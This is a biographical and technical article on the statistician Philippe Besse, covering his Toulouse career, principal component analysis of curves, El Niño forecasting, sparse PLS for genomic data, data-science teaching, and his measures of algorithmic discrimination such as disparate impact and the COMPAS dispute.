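# Philippe Besse, statistician and analyst of AI fairness and regulation

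## Career, posts and teaching in Toulouse

Philippe Besse is a French statistician and emeritus professor of mathematics at INSA Toulouse, a state engineering school. He is also a member of the Institut de Mathématiques de Toulouse (IMT), a laboratory that the city's universities share with the national research agency CNRS. He first worked on principal component analysis, a method that summarises many correlated measurements in a few new variables that keep as much of the variation as possible, and extended it to data in which each observation is a whole curve. He then turned to genomic data, later to the teaching of data science, and from about 2017 to discrimination by algorithms and the law on AI.

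The bylines of Besse's papers show the order of his posts, though not every date. In *Deux exemples d'analyse en composantes principales filtrantes* (Besse, 1980), he gave his address as the Laboratoire de Statistique et Probabilités of Université Paul Sabatier, for which he had written a report the year before. He was still there when he and Thomas-Agnan reviewed spline smoothing in *Le lissage par fonctions splines en statistique* (Besse and Thomas-Agnan, 1989), and in September 2005, the date on the lecture notes *Data mining I* (Baccini and Besse, 2005). By spring 2014 his byline listed INSA and the IMT, so he moved at some point in those nine years. *De Statisticien à Data Scientist* (Besse and Laurent, 2016) dates INSA's course in statistical learning to 2006, so he may have arrived around then.

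None of these publications gives the dates of his theses, professorship or retirement. He had retired by 27 June 2023, when he signed *Oublions l'« intelligence artificielle » !*, an op-ed by six authors in Le Point. He signed as emeritus professor of mathematics at "Université de Toulouse-INSA" and as a researcher of OBVIA, a Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI.

Besse's link with OBVIA is at least three years older than that. OBVIA's name appears beside INSA's in the footer of the January 2020 slides by Besse, Castets Renard and colleagues (2020), *Implications Juridiques & Éthique des Algorithmes d'IA*. ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute, appears in the same slides only as an example of active research on explaining opaque models, alongside DEEL, a French–Quebec project on dependable and explainable learning. This is not evidence that Besse held a post at ANITI, and he claimed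 no ties to it in either signature, whatever ties his co-authors Jean-Michel Loubes, a statistician, and Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor, may have had.

### Explaining and predicting

A statistician can fit a model to explain, which means finding out whether some factor matters, or to predict, in which case only the error on new cases counts. Most of what Besse later taught, and much of what he later criticised, depends on this difference.

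Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues (2018), in *L'IA du Quotidien peut elle être Éthique?*, trace the explanatory tradition to the 1930s and the work of Ronald Fisher. One of their examples is a drug trial. Take a linear model of a patient's outcome $y$,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p + \varepsilon,$$

where $x_1$ records whether the patient took the drug, the other $x$'s record age, weight and so on, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation. The investigator wants to know whether $\beta_1$ differs from zero. A statistical test answers while holding down the risk of declaring an effect where none exists. The model may forecast individual patients badly and still settle the matter.

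Their example of prediction is tomorrow's ozone level. The 2020 slides give a fitted equation for it:

$$\log(O_{\text{tomorrow}}) = 2.4 + 0.35\,\log(O_{\text{today}}) + 0.05\,\text{Dry} + 0.03\,T_{12} - 0.03\,Ne_9 + 0.1\,Vx_9.$$

Besides today's ozone, the terms stand for dry weather, the midday temperature, and cloud cover and wind at nine in the morning. A forecaster keeps only the terms that lower the error on days not used to fit the model. But a chemist could use the same equation to learn that, other things equal, 10% more ozone today goes with about 3.4% more tomorrow. Which kind of statistics this is depends on the purpose rather than the formula, as Besse and colleagues point out when they note that the same models can serve both purposes.

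By their account, the two uses separated in the late 1990s because reliable forecasts of some phenomena required more complicated algorithms: decision trees, random forests (which average many trees), support vector machines and neural networks. People who use these algorithms no longer test the influence of a factor.

Besse's name for this family is statistical learning. It means fitting a prediction rule to past examples so that it errs as little as possible on new cases. The analyst starts with a training sample, a set of past cases whose outcomes are known, and an algorithm adjusts a rule $f$ until it reproduces those outcomes well. Success on the training sample proves little, since a flexible enough rule can memorise it. So the analyst sets aside $m$ other cases and computes the average error there,

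$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far the prediction $f(x_i)$ lies from the true outcome $y_i$. In a yes-or-no problem this is simply the share of wrong answers.

A more complex rule has less bias, the error that comes from missing real structure, but more variance, because it fits chance features of its training sample and would come out differently on another. Besse and Laurent treat finding the best balance between the two as central to any course on the subject. The usual tool is cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test sample.

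In the 2018 paper, Besse and colleagues also say more bluntly that the algorithm looks for the past situation most like the present one and predicts accordingly, with no possibility of creativity. They rightly call this description schematic, since it fits nearest-neighbour methods almost literally but deep neural networks only loosely. It does explain why a statistician who works on prediction would come to worry about discrimination, because a rule that faithfully copies past decisions also copies their faults.

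### The statistician's changing job

Besse was teaching prediction before "data scientist" was a job title. His 2005 notes with Baccini open with a software vendors' slogan about finding a diamond in a heap of coal without dirtying one's hands, and the two propose to check it. The running example uses a file of 1,425 bank customers to predict who would want a premium Visa card.

Students first check the data for missing, wrong or extreme values and skewed distributions, which would otherwise cause artefacts in the model. They split the data at random into training, validation and test samples. They fit each method at several levels of complexity, keep the best level, and compare the resulting models on the test sample. They choose the final model for its predictive ability and robustness, and possibly also for its ease of interpretation.

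The bank had collected its data for other reasons, before anyone thought of the analysis. In *Big Data Analytics*, Besse, Garivier and Loubes (2014) treat analysing such data as the first of three upheavals in the statistician's work, each of which came roughly when data volumes grew a thousandfold. They start from the mid-century experiment, which was planned around one question and had about thirty individuals, at most four variables and a few kilobytes of data. Data mining brought megabytes in the late 1990s. Biotechnology then brought gigabytes, with tens of thousands of variables measured on a few dozen samples, so that unknowns far outnumbered observations. In the third upheaval, the number of individuals grows enormously and the data no longer fit on one machine.

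The scheme closely follows Besse's own career, since he had published on data mining and on genomic data before he turned to big data.

Besse mostly advised keeping calm about the third upheaval. *Statistique et Big Data Analytics* (Besse and Villa-Vialaneix, 2014) takes its subtitle from the Star Wars film *Attack of the Clones*, with "clones" referring to racks of identical servers. The article explains Hadoop, free software that stores data across thousands of machines and sends each calculation to the machine that holds the data. Hadoop requires every calculation to take a fixed form, in which each machine processes its own share of the data in a "map" step and the system combines the results in a "reduce" step.

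Linear regression survives this well. Its coefficients solve

$$X'X\beta = X'y,$$

where $X$ is the table of explanatory variables and $y$ the column of outcomes. Both products are sums over rows, so each machine can compute its part and the reduce step adds them up. The clustering method $k$-means fares worse. It assigns observations to the nearest of $k$ centres, recomputes the centres and starts again, and Hadoop writes everything to disk and rereads it at each round. Spark, a newer system, avoids this by keeping the data in memory.

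Besse and Villa-Vialaneix recommend Hadoop only when it is unavoidable. Adding memory or using a representative sample may solve the problem. They cite a comparison of ways to count US deaths by sex in 2009. Hadoop and R took 15 minutes on four servers and an hour on one, while a short Perl program took 15 seconds on one server. They concede that four servers is very few for Hadoop. The figures therefore show its overhead on a small job, not its performance at full scale.

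Their more serious complaint concerns validation. Tasks that occupy specialists in learning, such as choosing variables, tuning complexity and estimating error honestly, had largely disappeared from the big-data literature. Besse and Laurent recast the complaint as a trade-off by adding a third kind of error to bias and variance: optimisation error, which comes from limits on computing time and memory. One can tune any method carefully on a sample that fits on one machine, but with a smaller training set, or use all the data with the few methods that run on a cluster, often badly tuned. They regard the general question of which approach gives the smaller prediction error as wide open, and train students to find out by experiment.

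Besse also warned against expecting too much from volume. In the simplest case, where individual values vary around a mean with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ observations estimates that mean with variance $\sigma^2/n$, which shrinks towards zero. If one uses the same average to predict the next individual, the error has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

and this never falls below $\sigma^2$. Ten million records may forecast a flu epidemic and still not reveal whether one Monsieur Martin will catch it. Better explanatory variables can reduce $\sigma^2$ itself, so the formula sets no fixed ceiling on prediction. What Besse and Villa-Vialaneix hold is that some variability, in living things above all, is irreducible.

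A large volume of data does not guarantee that the data represent what they seem to. Besse and Laurent observe that a French internet provider knows which channel each subscriber's box is receiving, but not who is watching or whether the television is on. They conclude that data science is not a new science, that new markets and business models produced the label, and that the new challenges are "more technological than methodological". That judgement has held up for distributed storage but fits deep learning less well. They mention deep learning mostly in passing, yet it took up a sizeable part of their own syllabus three years later.

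### What INSA students learned

The statistics stream at INSA took about thirty students a year through the last two years of a five-year engineering degree. Its central course was 60 hours of statistical learning. Starting with the class of 2013, graduates found work as data scientists. Besse and Laurent remark that the school had unwittingly been training people for jobs that did not yet exist.

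In *Wikistat 2.0*, Besse, Guillouet and Laurent (2018) describe the programme's three layers as of October 2018. All applied mathematics students took the first, which ran from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to random forests and boosting, and included bias, discrimination and the right to an explanation. The second, for the statistical and probabilistic side, applied penalised regression, splines, wavelets and convolutional neural networks to signals, curves and images. Only data science specialists took the third, which covered tools: Spark for distributed data, Keras and TensorFlow for deep learning, and Google's cloud services. They distinguished cats from dogs in photographs, classified product descriptions from the retailer Cdiscount and built film recommendations. In one project, the students had to identify what a smartphone's owner was doing from its motion sensors.

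The courses taught R and Python side by side. Python was faster and had spread through the local aerospace industry, while R had much better statistical output and graphics. The teachers had already dropped software they had introduced only a few years earlier, such as Mahout, RHadoop and H2O. They kept Spark, with reservations. It prepared data well, but its more elaborate learning algorithms ran out of memory and crashed, and only its matrix factorisation for recommender systems clearly beat ordinary Python. This bears out the caution of 2014 fairly well, and Besse and colleagues give it as their reason for making self-teaching a main aim, on top of a base of optimisation, probability and statistics that does not go out of date.

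Wikistat makes this teaching public through two sites. The first, wikistat.fr, was online by 2014 and offers free course notes in French as short PDF documents, one per method or family of methods. In May 2016 the compiled notes on statistical learning drew 31,725 hits and those on exploratory statistics 11,536, with a visible share of visits from French-speaking Africa. Hits don't measure the number of readers, but these figures are large for master's-level mathematics. Besse and colleagues attribute them to the scarcity of such material in French. The second site, on the code-sharing platform GitHub, turns the course into notebooks that mix text with runnable code. They are organized into five "seasons" divided into episodes and link to the old notes.

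From 2015–16 the teachers also ran a prediction contest. Students recommended films the first year, then forecast the number of bicycles at hire stations, then corrected temperature forecasts from the weather service Météo-France. The 2019 edition asked whether a satellite photograph showed a wind turbine. For three months the organisers ranked teams publicly on one part of the test data, then based the final ranking on a part they had kept secret. A team that had tuned its model to the public part would fall in the final ranking and so learn about overfitting. Other universities joined, 55 teams entered in 2018, and the organisers expected more than 300 students the following year. Students also presented their method orally for their mark, and less competitive teams needed only to reach a baseline score.

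Seventy-five percent of the 2016 and 2017 graduates in applied mathematics had signed a contract before their final internship ended. Besse and colleagues find this encouraging, though they do not compare it with figures from other schools. They also warn that the job market was very likely to turn.

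## Principal components, curves and genomic data

Besse began with principal component analysis (PCA). *Analyse en Composantes Principales (ACP)*, a set of Wikistat notes from the Université de Toulouse, illustrates PCA with the average monthly temperatures of 32 French cities, a table of 32 rows and 12 columns. Nobody can plot points in twelve dimensions, so the analyst looks for the two or three directions in which the cities differ most.

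The first step is to subtract each column's mean, so that a city's row records how far it departs from the average city. If $X$ is the centred table and the $n$ cities have equal weight, the second step is to form the covariance matrix

$$S = \frac{1}{n}X'X.$$

The entry of $S$ for January and March is large and positive if cities with warm Januaries also tend to have warm Marches. The third step is to find the eigenvectors of $S$, the directions $v$ for which $Sv=\lambda v$. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is the direction of greatest spread, and $\lambda_1$ is the variance along it. Each later eigenvector is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. A city's score on a component is its centred row multiplied by the component's eigenvector.

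This calculation doesn't use the order of the months. Shuffling the columns would give the same components with their entries shuffled. But a year of temperatures is a curve, and March lies between February and April. Statisticians call such observations functional data. Ramsay and Silverman (2005) give the example of girls' heights, measured at unevenly spaced ages that could in general differ from girl to girl. The growth spurt of puberty also varies in timing and intensity. They conclude that PCA would help, but only once it is adapted to the uneven spacing and the smoothness of growth.

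### Distance between curves

With J. O. Ramsay, of McGill University's psychology department, Besse adapted principal components analysis (PCA) to $n$ functions, each measured at $p$ points, in *Principal Components Analysis of Sampled Functions* (1986). *Autoregressive Forecasting of Some Functional Climatic Variations* (2000), by Besse, Cardot and Stephenson, credits Deville with applying PCA to curves in 1974 and Dauxois and Pousse with an abstract theory in 1976. The 1986 paper added a way to use the curves' derivatives, such as speed and acceleration, within ordinary PCA.

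The curves $A=(1,1,1)$, $B=(2,2,2)$ and $C=(1,2,1)$, each measured at three equally spaced times, illustrate the idea. The usual squared distance, which adds the squared gaps at each time, is $1+1+1=3$ from $A$ to $B$ and $0+1+0=1$ from $A$ to $C$, so $C$ is nearer to $A$. But $A$ and $B$ are both flat, while $C$ rises and falls. Shapes can be compared by replacing each curve with its successive differences, a crude derivative. These are $(0,0)$ for both $A$ and $B$ and $(1,-1)$ for $C$. The squared distance from $A$ is now 0 for $B$ and 2 for $C$, so $B$ is nearer.

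One can get these new distances from the original values. If $D$ is the matrix that turns a curve into its differences, then

$$\|D(x-y)\|^2=(x-y)'M(x-y),\qquad M=D'D=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $M$ acts as a metric, a rule for measuring distance. Ordinary PCA uses the identity matrix as its metric. Besse and Ramsay showed that using derivative information is equivalent to changing the metric in classical PCA. The analyst follows the same steps but takes the eigenvectors of $SM$ instead of $S$.

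The components can change a great deal as a result. With the usual metric, the first component of the three curves accounts for 79% of the variation and puts $A$ and $B$ at opposite ends, with $C$ between them. With $M$, a single component accounts for all the variation and separates $C$ from the other two.

The curves also exist between the measuring points, where infinitely many functions fit the same $p$ values. The solution is to choose the function with the smallest norm, a measure of size that can include derivatives. Take, for illustration,

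$$\|f\|^2=f(0)^2+\int f'(t)^2\,dt.$$

The function with the smallest norm that passes through the points then joins them with straight lines. With times one unit apart, the integral in the norm equals the sum of squared differences, so the example above fits the theory exactly. The term $f(0)^2$ prevents two different curves from being at distance zero. With this term, the squared distances from $A$ are 1 for $B$ and 2 for $C$, so the order is still reversed. A norm built on the second derivative gives cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces, and other combinations of derivatives give generalised splines.

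Besse and Ramsay's argument relies on the reproducing kernel, a function $K(s,t)$ whose inner product with any $f$ in the space is $f(t)$. The function of smallest norm that passes through a vector of measured values $y$ is a weighted sum of the kernels at the measuring points. If $\mathbf{K}$ is the matrix of values $K(t_i,t_j)$, the weights are $\mathbf{K}^{-1}y$ and the squared norm is $y'\mathbf{K}^{-1}y$. PCA of whole curves therefore reduces to PCA of the table of measured values with $\mathbf{K}^{-1}$ as the metric.

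Besse and Ramsay's data example was tongue movement in speech, according to *Functional data analyses of lip motion* (Ramsay, Munhall and colleagues, 1996). They used it to show that sensitivity to derivatives can reveal interesting aspects of the data. Ramsay and colleagues explain that forces act most directly on acceleration, so muscle control may show up more clearly there than in position. If a movement is mainly harmonic, like that of a weight on a spring, a combination of position and acceleration may be more informative. *Approximation spline de l'analyse en composantes principales d'une variable aléatoire hilbertienne* (Besse, 1991) includes a suitable operator, $\theta^2D+D^3$, where $D$ now means differentiation. This operator gives zero for any pure oscillation of frequency $\theta$ about a fixed level, so only departures from that motion contribute to the integral.

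Derivatives also magnify measurement error. Suppose $C$ is really $A$ with a bad middle reading. The error adds 1 to the usual squared distance, 2 to the squared distance between first differences and 4 to that between second differences. Besse's 1991 article therefore reserves interpolation for very regular curves and handles noisy ones with smoothing splines, which need not pass through the measured points. He also calls the choice of metric fundamental and complains that commercial software hides this choice by silently using the identity matrix.

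### How many components to keep

The notes from Université de Toulouse list the usual rules for deciding how many principal components to keep. An analyst can keep enough to reach a set share of the variation, keep those with an eigenvalue above the average (which tends to keep too many), or plot the eigenvalues and stop at the elbow.

Besse (1992), in *PCA stability and choice of dimensionality*, proposed to keep the dimensions that would change little with another sample. Here PCA estimates a model in which each observation is a point in a space of $q$ dimensions plus noise. Let $P_q$ be the projection onto the true space and $\hat P_q$ the projection onto the estimated one. The loss is

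$$L_q=\tfrac12\|P_q-\hat P_q\|^2=q-\mathrm{tr}(P_q\hat P_q),$$

which is zero when the two spaces coincide. The criterion is the expected loss. Since nobody knows the true space, one has to estimate that expectation by resampling. The bootstrap redraws the sample with replacement, and the jackknife leaves out one observation at a time. Both require many repetitions of the PCA, a real expense in 1992. Besse used a Taylor expansion of the jackknife estimate to get an approximation from a single PCA:

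$$\hat R_q=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\sum_{j=q+1}^{p}\frac{\frac1n\sum_i (c_i^k)^2(c_i^j)^2}{(\lambda_j-\lambda_k)^2},$$

where $c_i^k$ is the score of observation $i$ on component $k$.

The denominator matters most. Suppose 201 observations give eigenvalues of 10, 4 and 3, with independent scores, so that each numerator is roughly $\lambda_k\lambda_j$. The estimated risk is about 0.009 for one dimension and seven times higher, 0.063, for two, because 4 and 3 are so close that another sample could easily mix their directions. A rule based on retaining at least 80% of the variation would keep two dimensions. With more variables, the estimated risk can also be lower for three dimensions than for two, since two directions that are hard to tell apart may still span a stable plane.

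On real data, Besse found the approximation easy to compute and accurate enough to help in choosing the dimension. For the French temperatures, the first axis is very stable and the plane of the first two is reliable, but later axes are so sensitive to small changes in the data that they may be noise. The graphical rules agree here. The approximation requires a sample that is large relative to the gaps between eigenvalues, so it is least dependable when those gaps are small. In *Application of Resampling Methods to the Choice of Dimension* (1993), Besse and de Falguerolles later used artificial and real data to compare the choices made by several bootstrap and jackknife versions with those of the naive rules.

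Cross-validation is another way to choose the dimension $q$. One hides part of the table, predicts it from $q$ components fitted to the rest, and keeps the $q$ with the smallest error. Wold proposed a version in 1978, and Eastment and Krzanowski another in 1982. *Sur l'usage de la validation croisée en analyse en composantes principales* (Besse and Ferre, 1993) discusses the use of this approach. Cross-validation measures how well the components reconstruct the data, so it may select a different dimension than a stability criterion would. A weak component can slightly improve the reconstruction even when its direction is too uncertain to interpret.

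### Forecasting El Niño a year ahead

By 2000, Besse was using the same tools for prediction. With Hervé Cardot and the climatologist David Stephenson, he studied El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, and the associated swing in air pressure. They used monthly sea surface temperatures from 1950 to 1996 for a stretch of the eastern equatorial Pacific, and monthly sea-level pressure at Tahiti. They treated each year as one curve and forecast the whole of the following year, whereas forecasters usually predicted a single month some months ahead.

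Their main model is a functional autoregression,

$$Y_{i+1}=\rho Y_i+\varepsilon_{i+1},$$

where $Y_i$ is the curve for year $i$ minus the average year, and $\rho$ is an operator that turns one curve into another. To estimate $\rho$, one has to divide the covariance between successive years by the covariance within a year. Components with tiny eigenvalues make that division explode. Besse and colleagues therefore smoothed the curves, kept the first $q$ principal components and did the division only there. A "local" version gives more weight to past years that resemble the latest one, in case the climate's behaviour drifts.

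They fitted the models on the first 36 years, choosing the settings that best predicted the last five of them, and then made ten forecasts, each one year ahead, for 1987 to 1996. One rival was SARIMA, a standard model for seasonal series that works month by month. The kernel methods average what followed similar episodes in the past. The simplest benchmark, climatology, repeats the average year. The mean squared errors were:

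| Forecast | Sea temperature | Tahiti pressure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Climatology | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| SARIMA | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| Kernel, month by month | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Kernel, whole curves | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Smooth autoregression | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Smooth autoregression, all 12 components | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Local autoregression | 0.53 | 0.82 |

The best functional forecast had 27% less error than climatology for temperature and 14% less for pressure. Besse and colleagues still judged none of the methods particularly skilful, and noted that climate models of the time could forecast El Niño only about six months ahead. With ten test years, a difference such as that between 0.53 and 0.55 means little. SARIMA's poor performance is much clearer for temperature than for pressure.

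Keeping four components for temperature and three for pressure also gave better forecasts than keeping all twelve. The splines mattered less, because the temperature curves were already so smooth that PCA followed by an ordinary autoregression on the scores gave very similar results without smoothing.

### Selecting genes

The work on curves applied directly to biology. dblp's *Philippe Besse* lists a 2007 paper by Déjean, Martin, Baccini and Besse on clustering gene-expression time series with the derivatives of smoothing splines. But the difficulty with most genomic data was that there were too few samples for the number of variables. Biologists also wanted to relate two tables of such data, for instance gene activity and the quantities of chemicals in the same cells.

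Lê Cao, Rossouw and colleagues (2008), in *A Sparse PLS for Variable Selection when Integrating Omics Data*, started from partial least squares (PLS). PCA looks for a combination of variables with maximum variance. PLS looks for two combinations, one from each table, with maximum covariance:

$$\max_{\|u\|=\|v\|=1}\operatorname{cov}(Xu,Yv).$$

With thousands of genes, nearly every entry of $u$ is nonzero, and a biologist learns little from a list of 3,000 weights. The sparse version, with Besse as last author, alternates between updating $u$ from $v$ and $v$ from $u$, and after each update applies

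$$g_\lambda(w)=\operatorname{sign}(w)\,(|w|-\lambda)_+$$

to every weight $w$. With $\lambda=0.2$, weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.7, 0.1 and 0, and the third variable drops out. When the weights settle, the analyst removes what this pair of combinations explains and looks for the next pair. The method thus selects variables while it relates the tables.

In simulated data with 5,000 genes and 40 samples, the average prediction error after two components was 0.92 for ordinary PLS and 0.56 for the sparse version with 20 genes per component. Lê Cao and colleagues selected much the same genes when they ranked the ordinary PLS weights and kept the largest. The gain in this case therefore came more from discarding irrelevant genes than from the method of choosing them.

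One real data set had 64 samples from rats given paracetamol, with 3,116 gene measurements and ten clinical measures. A selection of 150 genes predicted eight of the ten clinical measures better than all the genes did. Another set had 43 samples from five industrial wine yeasts at three stages of fermentation, with nearly 3,400 gene measurements and 22 aroma compounds. The first component separated the stages of fermentation, and the next two separated the strains. On those two components, the sparse method picked more genes with known or suspected roles in aroma production than ordinary PLS did. This is encouraging, but it depends on what biologists already knew or suspected, and Lê Cao and colleagues left the experimental checks for later.

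They also tested stability by reselecting 100 variables in each of ten bootstrap samples. In the rat data, both methods reselected about 74% of the original genes on the first component. The sparse version reselected more on the second (60% against 46%) but fewer on the third (28% against 35%), although the paper names only the yeast data as an exception to the sparse version's advantage. With 18 samples of the plant *Arabidopsis* and 22,810 gene measurements, only 38% of the selected genes reappeared even on the first component, so such a list is best treated as a set of candidates. For the biological data, Lê Cao and colleagues also set the number of selected variables by hand, because small samples can bias the cross-validated error that would otherwise guide the choice.

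In 2009, Lê Cao, Martin and colleagues adapted the method to pairs of tables in which neither is used to predict the other. In 2011, Lê Cao, Boitard and Besse extended it to classification, where the second table records which of several classes each sample belongs to. Lê Cao and Le Gall (2011), in *Integration and variable selection of 'omics' data sets with PLS*, reported very good overall performance and a clear advantage in computing time, though Lê Cao was not a neutral judge, having worked on the method herself.

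Sparse PLS is probably Besse's most cited line of work, though the 2008 article is probably not his most cited paper. Rankless' *Philippe Besse*, a profile based on the OpenAlex database, lists 36 papers with about 2,300 citations in total. It lists Lê Cao first among his co-authors and Simon Boitard second, well ahead of Debra Rossouw, who worked on the 2008 article. If they are ordered by citations to joint papers, which is how the profile selects top collaborators, the 2011 paper with Boitard now has more citations than the 2008 article.

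## Measuring discrimination by algorithms

Besse's work on discrimination began with a public debate. A French law of October 2016 had given the CNIL, the national data protection authority, the job of organising discussion of the ethics of digital technology, and the CNIL chose algorithms as its subject. The CNIL's *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (2017) records the launch on 23 January 2017, where the authority's president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, said that algorithms affected every sector of daily life and frightened the French. Besse contributed a paper to the debate with Castets-Renard and the mathematician Aurélien Garivier.

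In April, Castets-Renard (2017) reviewed the legal texts, chiefly the 2016 law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *Loyauté des traitements et décisions algorithmiques*. In a talk in Toulouse on 4 May, *Loyauté des Décisions Algorithmiques*, Besse (2017) asked what a statistician could check: whether anyone can explain a decision, how often the predictions are wrong, and whether they disadvantage a group. He called the legal framework imprecise and wondered who could inspect algorithms at all.

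Loubes then joined the other three, and they developed part of the contribution into a 2018 paper whose English title is "Can Everyday AI be Ethical?" By then a government-commissioned report by the mathematician Cédric Villani had called for a "discrimination impact assessment". Besse and colleagues observed that Villani had cited none of the American work on measuring discrimination, which goes back to the 1970s, and they used that work in their paper.

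### One ratio and its threshold

Suppose a bank approves 60 of 200 applicants from a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination. It approves 320 of the 800 other applicants. Disparate impact (DI) is the ratio of the two approval rates:

$$DI=\frac{P(Y=1\mid S=0)}{P(Y=1\mid S=1)}=\frac{0.30}{0.40}=0.75.$$

Here $Y=1$ is a favourable decision, $S=0$ is the protected group and $S=1$ is everyone else. Equal rates would give a DI of 1.

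The same counts give other measures. The gap between the rates is ten percentage points, and the odds ratio, which compares approvals per refusal, is 0.64. The 2017 slides list DI, under the name "relative risk", among several such measures. Besse and his co-authors conceded in 2018 that the literature offered too many definitions and that no law justified choosing any one. They chose DI because it was widespread.

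American regulators compare DI with a threshold of 0.8, as California first did in 1971. *Anticiper les Risques Juridiques des Systèmes d'IA* (Besse, 2021) quotes the federal hiring guidelines of 1978, under which agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer can answer that its criteria serve a business need. A smaller gap may also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. A presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, so the rule now matters less in practice than it did when Besse wrote about it.

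### How certain the ratio is

The bank's DI of 0.75 is below 0.8, but another thousand applicants would have given a different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of samples, often 95%. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, derived one for DI by writing it as a function of four averages:

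$$DI=\frac{x_1x_4}{x_2x_3}.$$

In the bank's case, $x_1=0.06$ is the share of all applicants who belong to the protected group and got a loan, and $x_2=0.32$ is the share who belong to the other group and got one. The protected group makes up $x_3=0.2$ of the applicants and the other group $x_4=0.8$. In a large sample, the errors in these four averages closely follow a normal distribution. The ratio is not an average, but near the true values it can be linearised by replacing it with its tangent. Its error is then approximately a weighted sum of the four errors, and the variance of that sum is easy to compute.

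With approval rates $q_0$ and $q_1$ and group sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$, the resulting standard error simplifies to

$$DI\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{n_0q_0}+\frac{1-q_1}{n_1q_1}}
=0.75\sqrt{\frac{0.7}{60}+\frac{0.6}{320}}\approx0.087.$$

The 95% interval is $0.75\pm1.96\times0.087$, or about 0.58 to 0.92. It excludes 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. But it contains 0.8, so the data do not show that the bank falls short of the American threshold. About 86% of the variance comes from the smaller group. If the rates stayed the same, the bank would need nearly 12,000 decisions before the interval excluded 0.8.

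The formula needs a reasonable number of favourable decisions in each group. Epidemiologists usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, which gives an interval of 0.60 to 0.94 here. Personnel psychologists had already published an interval for this ratio in 2000. Besse and his co-authors objected to the habit in machine learning of reporting fairness scores without a margin of error, and their objection holds whichever formula is used.

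In a well-known German loan dataset, Besse and colleagues found a DI of 0.77 by origin, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87, and concluded that discrimination could not be shown. But the formal test in the same paper makes the opposite assumption, that DI is at most 0.8 unless the data show otherwise, and the German bank would fail it. Whether to give the benefit of the doubt to the bank or to the applicants is a legal choice.

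### COMPAS and conflicting criteria

DI does not depend on whether the decisions are correct. This matters in the dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused the score of racial bias. According to Besse's 2017 slides, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of African Americans had received a high score, compared with 25% of white defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the score was fair by other measures.

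Both sides can be right about the numbers. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with more reoffenders in group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| High score | 500 | 400 |
| High score and reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| High score but do not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 40% | 27% |

A high score means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, and the score identifies 60% of the reoffenders in both. If a low score is the favourable outcome, the disparate impact (DI) is 0.83, which passes the American threshold. But someone in group A who will not reoffend is much more likely to get a high score than a non-reoffender in the other group. A court could equalise these false positive rates by using a separate cut-off for each group, but a high score would then mean a different risk in each.

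Besse and colleagues cite the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova for this conflict but misstate the condition behind it. They say that Northpointe had shown similar score distributions and similar error rates across the groups, and that higher false positive rates for African Americans followed necessarily from their higher rate of reoffending. Under those conditions, the group that reoffends more would normally have the lower false positive rate. If 40% of each group get a high score and the score is wrong for 40% of each group, the false positive rate is 30% in a group where 50% reoffend and 33% in one where 40% do. Chouldechova's result requires that a high score correspond to the same risk of reoffending in both groups, as it does in the table.

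The paper on confidence intervals estimates the disparate impact of COMPAS at 0.71 for 7,214 offenders, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.74. This estimate also fits badly with Northpointe's defence. The whole interval is below 0.8, yet the paper describes the level of discrimination as low.

Besse mainly complains that the parties argued about fairness before asking whether the score was any good. It was wrong 30 to 40% of the time. The 2018 paper cites a study in which people with no legal expertise, recruited online, predicted reoffending about as well as the score did, as did a linear model with two variables. A more accurate score would reduce the conflict. If the score in the example found 90% of reoffenders, and 90% of those with high scores went on to reoffend, the false positive rates would be 10% and 7%, so the gap would shrink from 13 points to about 3. The score's inaccuracy is a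 good argument against relying on COMPAS, but it is less help to a court that must decide anyway, because Besse does not compare the score with judges working without it.

### Removing the variable or switching it

Deleting sex or ethnic origin from the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because other variables carry the same information. Suppose a lender that doesn't record sex approves all full-time workers and no one else, and 40% of the women who apply work full time against 90% of the men. The DI is 0.44. A statistical learning algorithm can find such a rule without anyone intending it. Besse and his co-authors mention shopping habits, social media opinions and location data as possible substitutes for the deleted variables.

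Deletion also makes an audit harder, because nobody can compute DI without knowing who belongs to the protected group. In France this is a practical obstacle for ethnic origin, which employers are generally not allowed to record. Besse suggests inferring it from surnames, though this is less precise.

The 2018 paper also proposes an individual test. The auditor takes a test sample, switches each person's sex or origin while leaving everything else unchanged, and runs the algorithm again. According to the paper, anyone whose decision changes has suffered discrimination, even if there are too few such cases to be statistically significant. The procedure adapts a method that campaigners and researchers use to test employers, sending them paired applications that differ only in a name or a similar detail. French courts have accepted evidence from paired applications since 2002.

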